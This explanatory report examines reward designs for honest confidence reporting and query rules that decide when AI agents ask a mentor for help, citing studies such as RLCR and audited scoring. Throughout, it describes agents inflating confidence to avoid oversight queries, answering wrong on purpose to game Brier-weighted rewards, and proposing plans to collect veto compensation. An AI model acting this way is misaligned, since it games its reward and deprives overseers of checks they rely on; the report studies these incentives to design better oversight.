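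## Can an agent be rewarded for reporting its uncertainty honestly?

Developers can reward an agent for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers, and this works well when nothing else depends on the confidence it reports. If reporting low confidence triggers a penalized request for help from a mentor, developers also have to remove whatever the agent gains by avoiding that request. This requires knowing how much the agent loses by asking, which is hardest to estimate when the mentor may forbid the agent's plan.

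### Scoring the report

As the first section showed, an agent that optimizes only its Brier score does best by reporting its belief. To use the score as a reward, a developer can subtract it from 1 so that higher values are better. An agent with belief p that reports r can then expect

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²,

which is highest when r = p.

Used alone, this reward has a serious flaw because an agent can get a higher reward by deliberately choosing a wrong answer. The agent with the sales report, whose belief is 0.7, can expect at most 0.79 from its best answer. If it instead picks an obviously wrong time zone and reports a confidence of 0, it is certain to get 1.

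Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the flaw by combining the Brier score with a reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = y − (r − y)².

The model scores 2r − r² for a right answer and −r² for a wrong one. Its average score is p² − (r − p)², which is again highest when it reports honestly (r = p). Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. In the example, the model averages 0.49 with its best guess and an honest report, and 0 with the deliberate mistake.

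They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They also trained a separate version on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness.

| Test questions | Measure | Starting model | Correctness reward | RLCR |
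|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | ECE | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, after training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| | ECE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| | AUROC | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, after training on mathematics | Accuracy | 56.1% | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| | ECE | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | AUROC | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

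RLCR made stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss in correct answers. The RLCR prompt also includes an instruction to analyze uncertainty, but most of the gain came from the reward. Giving the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* uses a reward that is algebraically the same as RLCR's and reports a similar result, with ECE falling from 0.383 to 0.049 and accuracy rising slightly.

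However, an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. If a model reports a confidence of 0.8 but is right 60% of the time, a threshold of 0.8 will let through many guesses that the overseer would want to check.

### Rewards that a model can exploit

If the penalty on confidence is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the Brier penalty has weight k. A model that has probability p of being right and reports p has an expected reward of p − kp(1 − p). With k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer and report 0 confidence, which earns 0. With k no greater than 1, giving its best guess and reporting p is always at least as good.

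In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this behavior in training. When they rewarded Qwen2.5-3B only for its Brier score, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. The table shows its accuracy with less extreme rewards.

| Questions | Correctness only | Brier weight 1 (RLCR) | Brier weight 2 |
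|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, easy | 62.7% | 63.2% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA with sources removed, hard | 21.0% | 20.3% | 9.6% |

A weight of 2 made accuracy collapse on DeepMath but did not reduce it on BigMath, so a developer who tested only on BigMath could miss the problem. Some models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 instead of attempting a solution.

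This result rules out increasing the weight of the Brier penalty alone as a remedy for a query charge that is too high. In the earlier calculations, a weight of 10 or 100 reduced the exaggeration near the threshold, but they treated the agent's guess as fixed. An agent that chooses its own guess could escape such a heavy penalty by deliberately guessing wrong, reporting a confidence of 0 and letting the mentor supply the answer. A developer who wants accurate reports to count for more should scale up the whole RLCR reward, including the part for correctness.

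Proper scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives a reward of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the reported confidence. If a model believes its answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, reporting 0.9 lowers its expected reward by 0.13 and reporting 0.5 lowers it by 0.05, whereas under the Brier score both lower it by 0.04. Across most of their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily produced less of it. Such rewards may suit an overseer who fears unchecked mistakes more than unnecessary questions. But this rule lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions to 33%, compared with 53% for training on correctness alone.

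### Reports that cluster on a few values

Even a well-designed reward can teach a model only about the confidence reports it tries. In a study of reasoning models, Wang and colleagues sampled the confidence of three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had the same high confidence as right ones.

Reinforcement learning changes such habits slowly. If a model seldom reports low confidence, training pushes it only weakly toward doing so, even if the Brier score strongly favors a low report. The same applies to asking questions, if an agent rarely does so.

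When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error (ECE) fell during training, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not rise. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. However, averaged over eight mathematics test sets, the RLCR model had an AUROC of 0.824, against 0.719 for the starting model, so the evidence on whether RLCR improves AUROC is mixed.

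To address this, they add a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence, which is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). They then train on equal numbers of responses at each target, so the model learns to report low and middling confidence. With this step, RLCR's ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other subjects.

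Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, stop asking the model to write a number. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

from the probabilities the model gives them. This figure can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the written reports of models trained with RLCR and similar methods amounted to fewer than ten distinct levels. It also allows direct training. The developer can calculate how each parameter affects the figure and adjust it toward the right value, without waiting for the model to try a better report.

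Fan and colleagues' method might also protect confidence reports from a penalty on asking for help. The confidence figure has its own training loss, so adding the penalty to the rewards for the model's text would not directly favor higher figures. The penalty could still influence them through the parameters they share with the text, and nobody has tested the method with one.

### Canceling the agent's stake

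RLCR assumes that the report affects only the score. In the earlier example, the threshold was 0.8, the overseer's cost was 0.2 and the agent's cost was 0.5. If the agent also gets an RLCR score for its guess, whether or not it asks, then with a belief of 0.7 it can expect the following.

| Report | Decision | Task reward minus charge | RLCR score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Asks | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
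| 0.80 | Acts alone | 0.70 | 0.48 | 1.18 |
| 0.95 | Acts alone | 0.70 | 0.43 | 1.13 |

As before, the gain from avoiding the query far outweighs the small loss in score, so the agent exaggerates.

Boutilier's solution is to pay the agent a proper score and deduct its *stake*, meaning whatever it gets from the decision that its report triggers:

payment = score − stake.

The agent still receives the stake, so the developer's deduction cancels it and only the score remains. In the example, the developer deducts 0.5 if the agent asks. If the agent acts alone, the developer deducts 1 for a right action and nothing for a wrong one. The agent's total then equals the fourth column of the table, where the honest report of 0.70 is best. Boutilier proves that a payment rule guarantees honest reports only if it has this form.

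A mayor would have to pay a forecaster real money, and enough of it that the forecaster agrees to take part. A developer has neither problem, because the reward is a number used in training and the model cannot decline to take part. The forecaster also doesn't need to know in advance how the mayor will use the forecast. An overseer could therefore change the threshold later without giving a fully compensated agent a new reason to misreport.

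Compensation removes the penalty from the agent's calculation, but each query still takes up overseer time valued at 0.2. If the agent's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.8 sends 80% of tasks to the mentor, which uses time valued at 0.16 per task on average. An overseer who can't spare that much time can lower the threshold to 0.6 to send only 60%. Honest reports let the overseer predict how many queries each threshold would produce and how many errors it would let through.

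The weakness of full cancellation is that the agent no longer gains or loses anything from the decision itself. A developer can instead replace the agent's stake with the overseer's by refunding 0.3 of each 0.5 charge. The agent then loses 0.2 by asking, as the overseer does, so a query benefits both in exactly the same cases. This refund also fits Boutilier's formula. If the developer sets the entire charge, the refund is equivalent to charging 0.2 in the first place. It is more useful when part of the agent's loss comes from elsewhere, such as the ratings of users who dislike interruptions.

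The two approaches differ greatly when the developer misjudges the agent's loss. Suppose the developer thinks the agent loses 0.45 by asking, when it really loses 0.5.

| Payment | Beliefs the agent inflates | Overseer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR score without compensation | 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.791 |
| Stake canceled, with an error of 0.05 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.795 |
| Stake replaced by the overseer's, with an error of 0.05 | 0.75 to 0.80 | 0.819 |
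| Honest reports | none | 0.820 |

After cancellation, only the score discourages the agent from exaggerating, whereas an agent that shares the overseer's stake also loses something whenever it avoids a useful query. Near the threshold, the score hardly changes with the report, so the leftover gain of 0.05 is enough to bring back most of the exaggeration. The overseer would then do better to ignore the reports and always ask, which yields 0.800. Multiplying the score by 10 after cancellation would narrow the range of beliefs that the agent exaggerates to between 0.73 and 0.80.

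The incentive to report honestly depends on the sizes of the rewards, so the training method has to preserve them. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which rescales them differently for each task and could upset the balance between them. Tan and colleagues left this division out of their experiments.

An agent that signals doubt without stating a number needs only a correct price. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* also describes a model that can write a special marker when its reasoning seems unreliable, which can prompt a search for documents. A right answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earns −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Using the marker is worthwhile when

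3.5p > 5p − 2(1 − p),

or when p is below about 57%. To move this threshold to 80%, a developer would have to raise the penalty for an unmarked error from 2 to 6.

This reward subtracts 1.5 when the model expresses doubt about a right answer, yet training raised the share of wrong answers with a marker of doubt from 38.0% to 58.7%. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, although some of that may reflect better formatting, because the original model often failed to finish with an answer in the required form. A penalty for expressing doubt therefore need not suppress it if unacknowledged errors are penalized heavily enough.

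### Random audits

To score the agent, somebody has to find out whether its guess was right. The mentor's answer usually shows this when the agent asks, but perhaps nobody checks when it acts alone. If the developer scored only the cases that led to a query, the agent could avoid being scored by reporting a confidence of 0.8 or more.

An *audit* is a check of a case chosen at random, regardless of what the agent reported. The developer sets the probability of an audit, ε, before seeing the report, and divides the score of each audited case by ε. Unaudited cases score zero. If ε is 0.1, about one case in ten is audited and its score is multiplied by ten, so the average score for any report, and therefore the best report, is the same as if the developer had checked every case.

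Rare audits make the reward noisier. If F is the score in a fully checked case, the variance with audits is

E[F²]/ε − (E[F])².

For an honest agent with a belief of 0.7, the RLCR score has a variance of 0.41 when the developer checks every case. The variance rises to 1.06 when the developer checks half the cases, to 6.3 when they check one in ten, and to 32 when they check one in fifty. The agent's incentives are unchanged on average, but many more training attempts are needed to detect them.

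Audits can expose false beliefs that a weak automatic check misses. In the earlier example, six of eight attempts at the sales report used the wrong time zone and still passed. If the developer audits each attempt with a probability of 0.1, they have a 47% chance of catching at least one of the six. If an audit finds an error in an attempt that the agent reported with 0.9 confidence, that attempt scores −8.1.

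Audits also take up time that the threshold is supposed to save. If the overseer loses 0.2 per audit, as it does per query, auditing a tenth of all cases loses it 0.02 per task. That equals its gain from honest reports in the example (0.820, versus 0.800 for always asking). But the mentor has already answered the 80% of cases that led to a query. If those answers settle whether the guesses were right, only audits of the other 20% take extra time, and the loss falls to 0.004 per task. A developer who trains the agent on tasks with known answers needs no audits.

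### Agents that can see what each report pays

Zhou and colleagues combined compensation with audits in a setting where six agents compete for two places. *Compensated proper scoring* (CPS) is Boutilier's rule with audited Brier scores. It deducts the benefit an agent gets from being selected, so the agent's reward depends only on its score.

Their own *audited pivot scoring mechanism* (APSM) adds two more payments. A selected agent earns a credit if an audit finds its contribution relevant, and it pays for the value that its selection takes away from the others. If there is a single place worth 1 and the best rival reports 0.6, an agent that takes the place earns, on average, its own chance of being relevant and pays 0.6. It therefore gains only if its chance is above 0.6, which is when the platform should prefer it. Like the refund in the query example, this gives the agent a stake in the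 right decision.

The researchers tested both rules on the same 200 web search queries as before, but this time they gave each agent a tool that listed the expected reward for every permitted report. The tool didn't identify the highest reward, and the model made the final choice.

| | Brier score without compensation | CPS | APSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between report and the agent's earlier confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
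| Agents that exaggerated their way past the cutoff | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the same selection as honest reports | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
| Agents that chose a report with the highest expected reward | 78.3% | 93.7% | 86.7% |

The tool itself did not make the agents honest. Without compensation, more of them exaggerated past the cutoff when they had the tool than when they worked out the payoffs themselves (51.6%, as described earlier). Better calculation strengthens the effect of an incentive, whether it encourages honesty or exaggeration.

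The small gaps are also weaker evidence of honesty than they seem, because the agents saw their earlier confidence and a list of expected rewards, so they could report honestly by finding the largest number in the list. Zhou and colleagues did not test either compensated rule without the tool, and they did not train any model on the rewards. Training might not need such a tool, because it makes highly rewarded reports more common whether or not the model can calculate the rewards, but this is untested.

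In simulations where a program chose the report with the highest payoff, both rules reproduced the honest selection on every query when the platform knew exactly how much selection was worth to the agents. When the platform's figure was wrong by 5%, APSM did so on 46.5% of queries and CPS on about 15%. The calculation for the query example shows the same pattern, in which small errors matter much more when the score alone restrains the agent. In another test with noisy estimates of the payoffs, CPS performed about as well as APSM only when the researchers gave the Brier score eight times the weight, which multiplies the score's contribution to the variance by 64.

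Rare audits had a drawback here too. Compared with full checking, an audit probability of 0.1 made the variance of the payments 15 times as high on the search task and 30 times as high on a second task, diagnosing database faults. At that probability, the platform audited none of the six agents in more than half of the rounds.

### What the developer has to know

To compensate an agent for asking for help, the developer needs to know how much reward the agent loses by asking, which is hard to calculate when the mentor can forbid actions. In the earlier example, a veto of the database job lowered the agent's reward by 0.6, and no fixed bonus per query could cancel that loss in every case. But the developer can wait for the mentor's answer and add 0.6 to the reward only if the answer is a veto. If the agent assigns a 90% probability to a veto, its expected loss and expected bonus are both 0.54.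 If it assigns 10%, both are 0.06. Because the two amounts cancel at any probability, the developer does not need to know how likely the agent thought a veto was.

The developer does have to know the 0.6, which is the difference between what the agent earned after the veto and what it would have earned by going ahead. The developer can't observe the second amount directly, because a vetoed job never runs. It might be possible to run the job in a copy of the system, but a copy can't reproduce the consequences of many actions, such as sending a message to a customer.

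If the developer compensates the agent too little for a veto, the agent still gains by exaggerating its confidence to avoid the mentor. If the compensation is too large, such as 0.7 for a loss of 0.6, the agent gains 0.1 from each veto and has a reason to propose plans that the mentor will reject. Zhou and colleagues exclude this second problem by assuming that agents complete their contributions before the compensation can influence them. That assumption does not hold for an agent that learns to plan and to report at the same time.

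Even exact compensation gives the agent no reason to avoid plans that deserve a veto. A developer could add a penalty for harmful plans that is the same on average whether a query or an audit uncovers the harm. The agent would then gain nothing by hiding such a plan from the mentor, and would do better not to propose it.

The developer also needs to define "right" so that it covers the mentor's objections. An agent can honestly report that the database job will finish without reporting whether the mentor would object. If the agent instead reports the probability that the mentor would approve the action, the developer can audit the report by showing the mentor the case.

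Boutilier's rule assumes that everyone eventually learns the truth, whichever decision the report led to. This is reasonable for rain forecasts, but a mentor can be mistaken. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the mentor is right 90% of the time. An agent that is 95% sure of its answer should expect the mentor to agree only 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). If the mentor's verdict determines the score, the agent does best by reporting 86%. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can distort the confidence a model learns to report.

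Finally, Zhou and colleagues assume that agents care only about the current round. This fits training on separate short tasks fairly well, because the reward for one task does not depend on the reports in another, but it does not fit long tasks. If an agent may ask only two questions during a week's work, asking one on Monday may leave it unable to ask a more important one on Friday, and a reward that offsets only Monday's penalty does not make up for that loss. An agent may also find that reporting high confidence early in a task leads the overseer to check it less later. To cancel that benefit, the developer would have to estimate how much being checked less is worth to the agent over the rest of the task.

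## Who should decide when a question is asked?

To reward an agent for honest reports, the developer has to know how much the agent loses by asking. The alternative is to set up the system so that the agent loses nothing by asking. The agent or a separate model supplies a confidence estimate, something else decides whether to send a query, and the estimator's training doesn't depend on how many queries follow.

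### A budget for questions

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that may consult a human expert on only a limited share of cases. Its standard predictor uses only the ordinary input, such as an X-ray. Its enriched predictor also uses information from the expert, such as a diagnosis or a statement of how sure the expert is. For each case, a selector chooses between the two predictors before the expert has contributed anything.

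Combining what the machine and the expert know can give more accurate answers than handing the case to the expert. Suppose two yes-or-no facts determine which of four labels is correct, and the machine has one fact while the expert has the other. Each is right half the time, so a system that picks one of their answers is too, but a predictor that receives both facts is always right.

Write Δ for the expected loss of the standard predictor on a case minus that of the enriched predictor, and B for the share of cases the system may ask about. With both predictors fixed, Pugnana and colleagues prove that the best selector asks when Δ > τ, where

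τ = inf {λ ≥ 0 : P(Δ > λ) ≤ B}.

τ is the lowest threshold that keeps the system within its budget. The proof assigns a penalty λ to each query, so the selector can treat every case separately and ask whenever Δ is above λ. Raising λ until the share of cases in which it asks falls to B gives τ. If the loss is the chance of an error, Δ equals q − p, and the result is the asking rule from the first section with τ in place of the query cost. The theorem assumes that Δ varies continuously, so that no large group of cases ties at the threshold.

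Ten invented cases show how this works.

| Case | Chance of error alone | Chance of error with the mentor's answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

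With a budget of three queries, the threshold is 0.25 and the system asks about cases 2, 3 and 5. Expected errors fall from 3.10 to 2.05. Asking about the three least certain cases would reduce them only to 2.30, because those include case 1, which the mentor can hardly help with. If the mentor becomes busier and the budget shrinks to one query, the threshold rises to 0.35 and the system asks only about case 2. The estimates in the table are the same under both budgets.

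If an estimator is trained only to predict errors, shrinking the budget does not push it to report less uncertainty, because its training loss is the same whether or not a case leads to a query. That changes if training also penalizes each query. The estimator could then avoid the penalty on case 5 by lowering its reported uncertainty from 0.35 to 0.25, and case 6 would be queried instead. If the developer kept recalculating the threshold to use up the budget, overstating confidence equally in every case would not reduce the number of queries. The penalty would still favor higher reported confidence, so the reports might keep rising until they bunched together and no longer ranked the cases.

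Pugnana and colleagues tested their method on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each examined for four conditions by at least three physicians. They used a separate tenth of the data to set the threshold for each budget. When the expert said only whether the patient was healthy, the method did no better than handing cases over to the expert. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each condition, it was up to about 5% more accurate, with the largest gain when it could ask about 90% of the images. It had to be able to ask about at least 95% of the images to beat both the machine alone and the simulated expert alone. The richer feedback pooled several physicians' opinions, so collecting it would take more human time than getting one verdict.

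Penalizing queries during training sometimes improved accuracy. One version of the system trained the enriched predictor first, relied on it too heavily and neglected the standard predictor. A penalty of 0.2 per query raised this version's accuracy by as much as 16% when it could ask about only a tenth of the images. In a version that trained all the parts together, the penalty slightly reduced accuracy. The experiment did not test whether the penalty distorted the selector's estimates.

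A developer can also set a budget for each task. *CONTRA* (2026) gives coding agents five questions per task and adds a separate procedure that searches widely for possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. It had a higher F1 score for asking the right questions than methods that let the model decide, with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those methods often missed necessary questions.

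### A separate model that predicts errors

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labor to content moderation. A language model judges whether a post or video breaks a rule. A ridge regression, a much simpler linear model that keeps its coefficients small, then predicts whether that judgment is correct. Its inputs include the language model's answer probabilities, the language model's stated confidence, and two flags the language model can raise, one for insufficient evidence and one for cases the policy does not cover. If the predicted chance of a correct judgment is below a threshold, a human reviews the case.

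The researchers train the regression on judgments labeled right or wrong, then choose the threshold that minimizes the cost of errors and reviews. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on about 900 judgments of text, 150 of them wrong. The simple rule uses the gap between the probabilities of the model's two most likely answers. The numbers of missed errors are calculated from the published F1 scores.

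| Rule | Reviews | Errors missed | Published cost | Cost counting each error once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask for review | 0 | 150 | $127 | $127 |
| Best simple rule | 331 | about 33 | $132 | about $207 |
| Separate predictor | 148 | about 45 | $38 | about $118 |

The last column differs because the study's formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It adds a penalty for every missed error and also subtracts a credit for every error a reviewer catches, although a caught error is already excluded from the missed ones. Without the extra credit, the separate predictor's total penalty is still far lower than the simple rule's, but only about 7% lower than the total from never asking.

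In the study, a review counts as 64% as bad as an error. If reviewers are always right, the asking rule calls for a review only when the model's chance of being right is below 36%. The double credit raises that threshold to 68%. An outside rule can therefore give reviews the wrong weight, just as a training reward can, but it is easier to correct.

The predictor did less well on 1,500 videos in 12 languages. Under the published formula, it reduced the cost for GPT-4o-mini from $37 to $22 but saved nothing for Qwen3-14B or an 11-billion-parameter Llama model. It also needs labeled examples, about 3,500 for the text task. Removing the model's stated confidence from the predictor's inputs raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%, so self-reports remain useful when another model weights them.

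*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of the agent's past work. Each entry contains a task, the agent's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson the agent wrote after learning the outcome. For a new task, the system finds the 50 most similar entries, giving weight to similar stated confidence, and calculates how often they succeeded. It also shows the agent these entries, asks for a revised confidence, and averages this with the success rate. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps, average AUROC across four models rose from 0.72 for stated confidence to 0.86 with this method.

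The grades have to come from outside the agent. When the agent graded its own work, the record was less useful than one with no outcomes, because the agent mislabeled the confident mistakes the record was meant to identify. Grades from a separate language model, which agreed with the true grades 91% of the time, preserved most of the benefit. Another model's record also worked, although AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 lower on five of six datasets.

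A record can correct reports that are uniformly too high by replacing a stated 0.9 with the usual success rate at that confidence, but if training has erased the differences between reports, the record cannot restore them. When Zhang and colleagues stopped using stated confidence to find similar entries, AUROC fell by 0.12 on agent tasks. Further training also makes old entries less relevant, because they describe an agent that reported its confidence differently. A probe could replace either estimator, but it too would need refitting after training.

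### Query rules built into an agent

Some theoretical agents have a query rule built into their definition. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with a set of *world-models*, each a hypothesis about how actions lead to observations and rewards. The agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. A higher β makes the agent more pessimistic because it includes more of the unlikely models.

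The agent also has a set of hypotheses about how its mentor behaves. At each step it draws one of these and one world-model at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value X of letting that mentor act in that world. With Y as the worst-case value of the agent's own best plan and Z as a random positive number, it hands the decision to the mentor when

X > Y + Z, or when Y = 0.

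Suppose the agent with the sales report can run its database job now or wait. Its four world-models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Running the job is worth 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second, but 0 in the third, where it brings down the database. Waiting is worth 0.4 in all four. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three models, so waiting has the best worst-case value, 0.4. If the sampled value of the mentor's choice is 0.85 and Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent has a 22.5% chance of deferring and otherwise waits. With β = 0.85, it considers only the first two models, in which the job is worth at least 0.8. The chance of deferring falls to 2.5%, and the agent usually runs the job.

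Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world and the mentor's true behavior are among the agent's hypotheses, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and the probability of deferring approaches zero. Deferring declines because the agent learns enough for its worst-case plan to match what it estimates the mentor could achieve, not because of any penalty on queries. Both results describe behavior in the limit and don't bound the number of queries along the way.

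They also prove a safety result about any kind of event that has never happened and is not too hard to compute from the agent's history. By moving β close enough to 1, the designer can make it as unlikely as desired that the agent will ever be the first to cause such an event, even without knowing which events to fear. However, Cohen writes in an online summary of the design that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and that its usefulness at the necessary level of pessimism is unclear.

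Other designs replace pessimism with assumptions about similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably also safe in similar ones. Their agent tries to maximize the chance of never causing a catastrophe, and can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, provided the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn. Without that condition, any agent must either keep asking or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

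Cohen and Hutter's agent can be computed only with very simple sets of models, so a practical version would have to approximate it, perhaps with a neural network. If training penalized that network for queries, it could lose the property that makes the design safe. In the example, the third world-model accounts for most of the queries. Ignoring it cuts the probability of deferring from 22.5% to 2.5%, whether the agent has found evidence against it or has only learned that considering it leads to penalties.

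A penalty for inaccurate predictions would not prevent this. The proof of the safety result relies on a warning model, a world-model that matches reality until the unprecedented event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event, the warning model and the true one make identical predictions, so exact Bayesian updating leaves their relative probability unchanged. A network could discard the warning model without making any of these predictions worse, and it would then ask fewer questions. Training the world-models on observations alone and calculating the query rule outside the network would remove that incentive, although the proof would still not cover the network's approximation errors.

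### How informative is confidence in software tasks?

In the programming study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence barely differed between successes and failures. Estimates made after the work had AUROCs of 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Estimates made beforehand were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. Rescaling could have reduced the GPT model's ECE to 0.01 without improving its AUROC. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 0.7, so a threshold at that level would have let most failures through.

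Zhang and colleagues found confidence more informative on another set of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified. Stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.83 for their four models, and the record of past work raised this to between 0.78 and 0.85. The difference does not seem to come from Kaddour and colleagues' use of a second copy of the model to judge the work, since Zhang and colleagues also tried a separate judge and got AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.83. The tasks may explain more of it, since Kaddour and colleagues chose tasks from SWE-bench Pro that required changes to about four files on average. They also used only 100 tasks, so the GPT model's true AUROC could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70. A developer would have to measure how informative confidence is on the agent's own work before relying on a threshold.

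Most of these figures describe finished work. A check at the end can keep a faulty program out of a product, but it comes too late if an agent has already deleted a database.

Low confidence also doesn't show what kind of help an agent needs. A task may be hard even though the request is clear, or easy except for one missing detail that only the user knows. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), agents report separate figures for their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. A fixed rule sends a question whenever that uncertainty reaches a threshold. In simulated household tasks, half of them deliberately incomplete, the average F1 score for asking was 73% higher than with a prompt that requested a single confidence figure. These agents received no training, but if a developer later trained them with a penalty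 for asking questions, they would gain by understating their uncertainty about the request.

### What the rule and the agent can each see

An agent may fail to ask even when the stakes are high. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on vague instructions for managing software systems. The agents asked more often as it became less clear which item the user meant, since they could list the candidates and ask which one was right. The prospect of wider damage, which signaled danger without pointing to a missing fact, did not have the same effect. The surrounding software also mattered. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex as in another program, possibly because Codex has an explicit tool for asking questions.

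An outside rule can be based directly on an action's consequences. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier that reviews each action before the agent runs it, checking for potentially destructive ones such as mass file deletion. This check can work even when the agent is confident.

But such a rule can miss what the agent knows. For example, a command that regenerates a sales report looks harmless, and only the agent knows that it guessed the time zone. Many of the gaps in HiL-Bench also became apparent only as the agent explored. In the experiment by You and colleagues, an outside rule made better decisions mainly because it applied the penalty for asking correctly, but the question and both possible answers were already fixed. In ordinary work, someone also has to notice what is missing and put it into words. Pugnana and colleagues leave the choice of what to ask as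 an open problem.

A developer could let the agent ask about the doubts it notices and use the outside rule to trigger additional questions in cases with serious consequences. The penalty on the agent's own questions would have to not be too large, or the agent would again have an incentive not to report the doubts that the outside rule can't detect.

### When developers prefer agents that ask less

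Even if no training reward depends on queries, developers choose which versions of an agent to keep. Suppose several versions differ only in how far their reported confidence is from their actual confidence. The other assumptions are the same as in the earlier calculations, with a query cost of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.8.

| Version | Share of tasks with a query | Tasks completed correctly | Overseer's average score |
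|---|---|---|---|
| Understates by 0.1 | 90% | 99.5% | 0.815 |
| Honest | 80% | 98.0% | 0.820 |
| Overstates by 0.1 | 70% | 95.5% | 0.815 |
| Overstates by 0.2 | 60% | 92.0% | 0.800 |

A developer who wants fewer interruptions might pick the third version over the honest one. With 200 test tasks, chance could easily explain a 2.5-point difference in success, while the drop in queries would be obvious. If the developer builds the next versions from the chosen version and selects the same way again, exaggeration can build up even though no version was penalized for asking.

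Developers have reasons to want fewer interruptions. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though that difference may partly reflect which customers chose auto mode. The company also tested 1,053 paid participants by disguising a dangerous command as a routine prompt. Participants caught it 13.6% of the time, and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, compared with 89% for auto mode. These were requests for permission, which differ from questions about what a user wants. But if people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, each extra query makes the mentor less reliable on later ones, which is an argument for a budget on queries.

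A budget also gives developers a fairer way to compare versions. If they set each version's threshold so that it asked about exactly 80% of the tasks, all four versions in the table would ask about the same tasks and complete 98% correctly. Exaggerating confidence would bring no advantage, and a version that had learned more about the work would score higher. The comparison would still not reveal a version that exaggerates only when it expects a veto, unless developers also counted the harm that the mentor would have prevented.
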